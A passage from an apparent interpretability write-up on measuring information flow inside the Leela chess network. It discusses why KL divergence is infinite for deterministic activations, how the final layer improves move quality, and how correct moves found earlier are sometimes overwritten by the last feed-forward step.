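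One obstacle to measuring the bits inside the network is that a trained network normally computes exactly one set of activations for a given input. If removing the planning part changes those activations, each set has probability 1 in one version and 0 in the other, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. That divergence is an upper limit on the divergence between the outputs, and an infinite limit doesn't constrain it. Getting a finite figure requires adding noise or using a spread of inputs, and the result then depends on which noise or inputs the researcher picks.

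Second, the inequality applies to everything the network passes on, while a probe or an early reading shows only part of it. Leela's last layer raises the policy's rating by about 600 points without creating new bits, because the activations after 14 layers already contained information that the early reading didn't convert into good moves.

Bits can also be lost inside the network, as they are in the forgotten puzzles. In 63.4% of those positions, the correct move is still the top choice just before the last feed-forward step, the final calculation that the last layer performs on each square. That step then replaces it with another move. Someone who sees only the move played can't distinguish this from a network that never found the solution.
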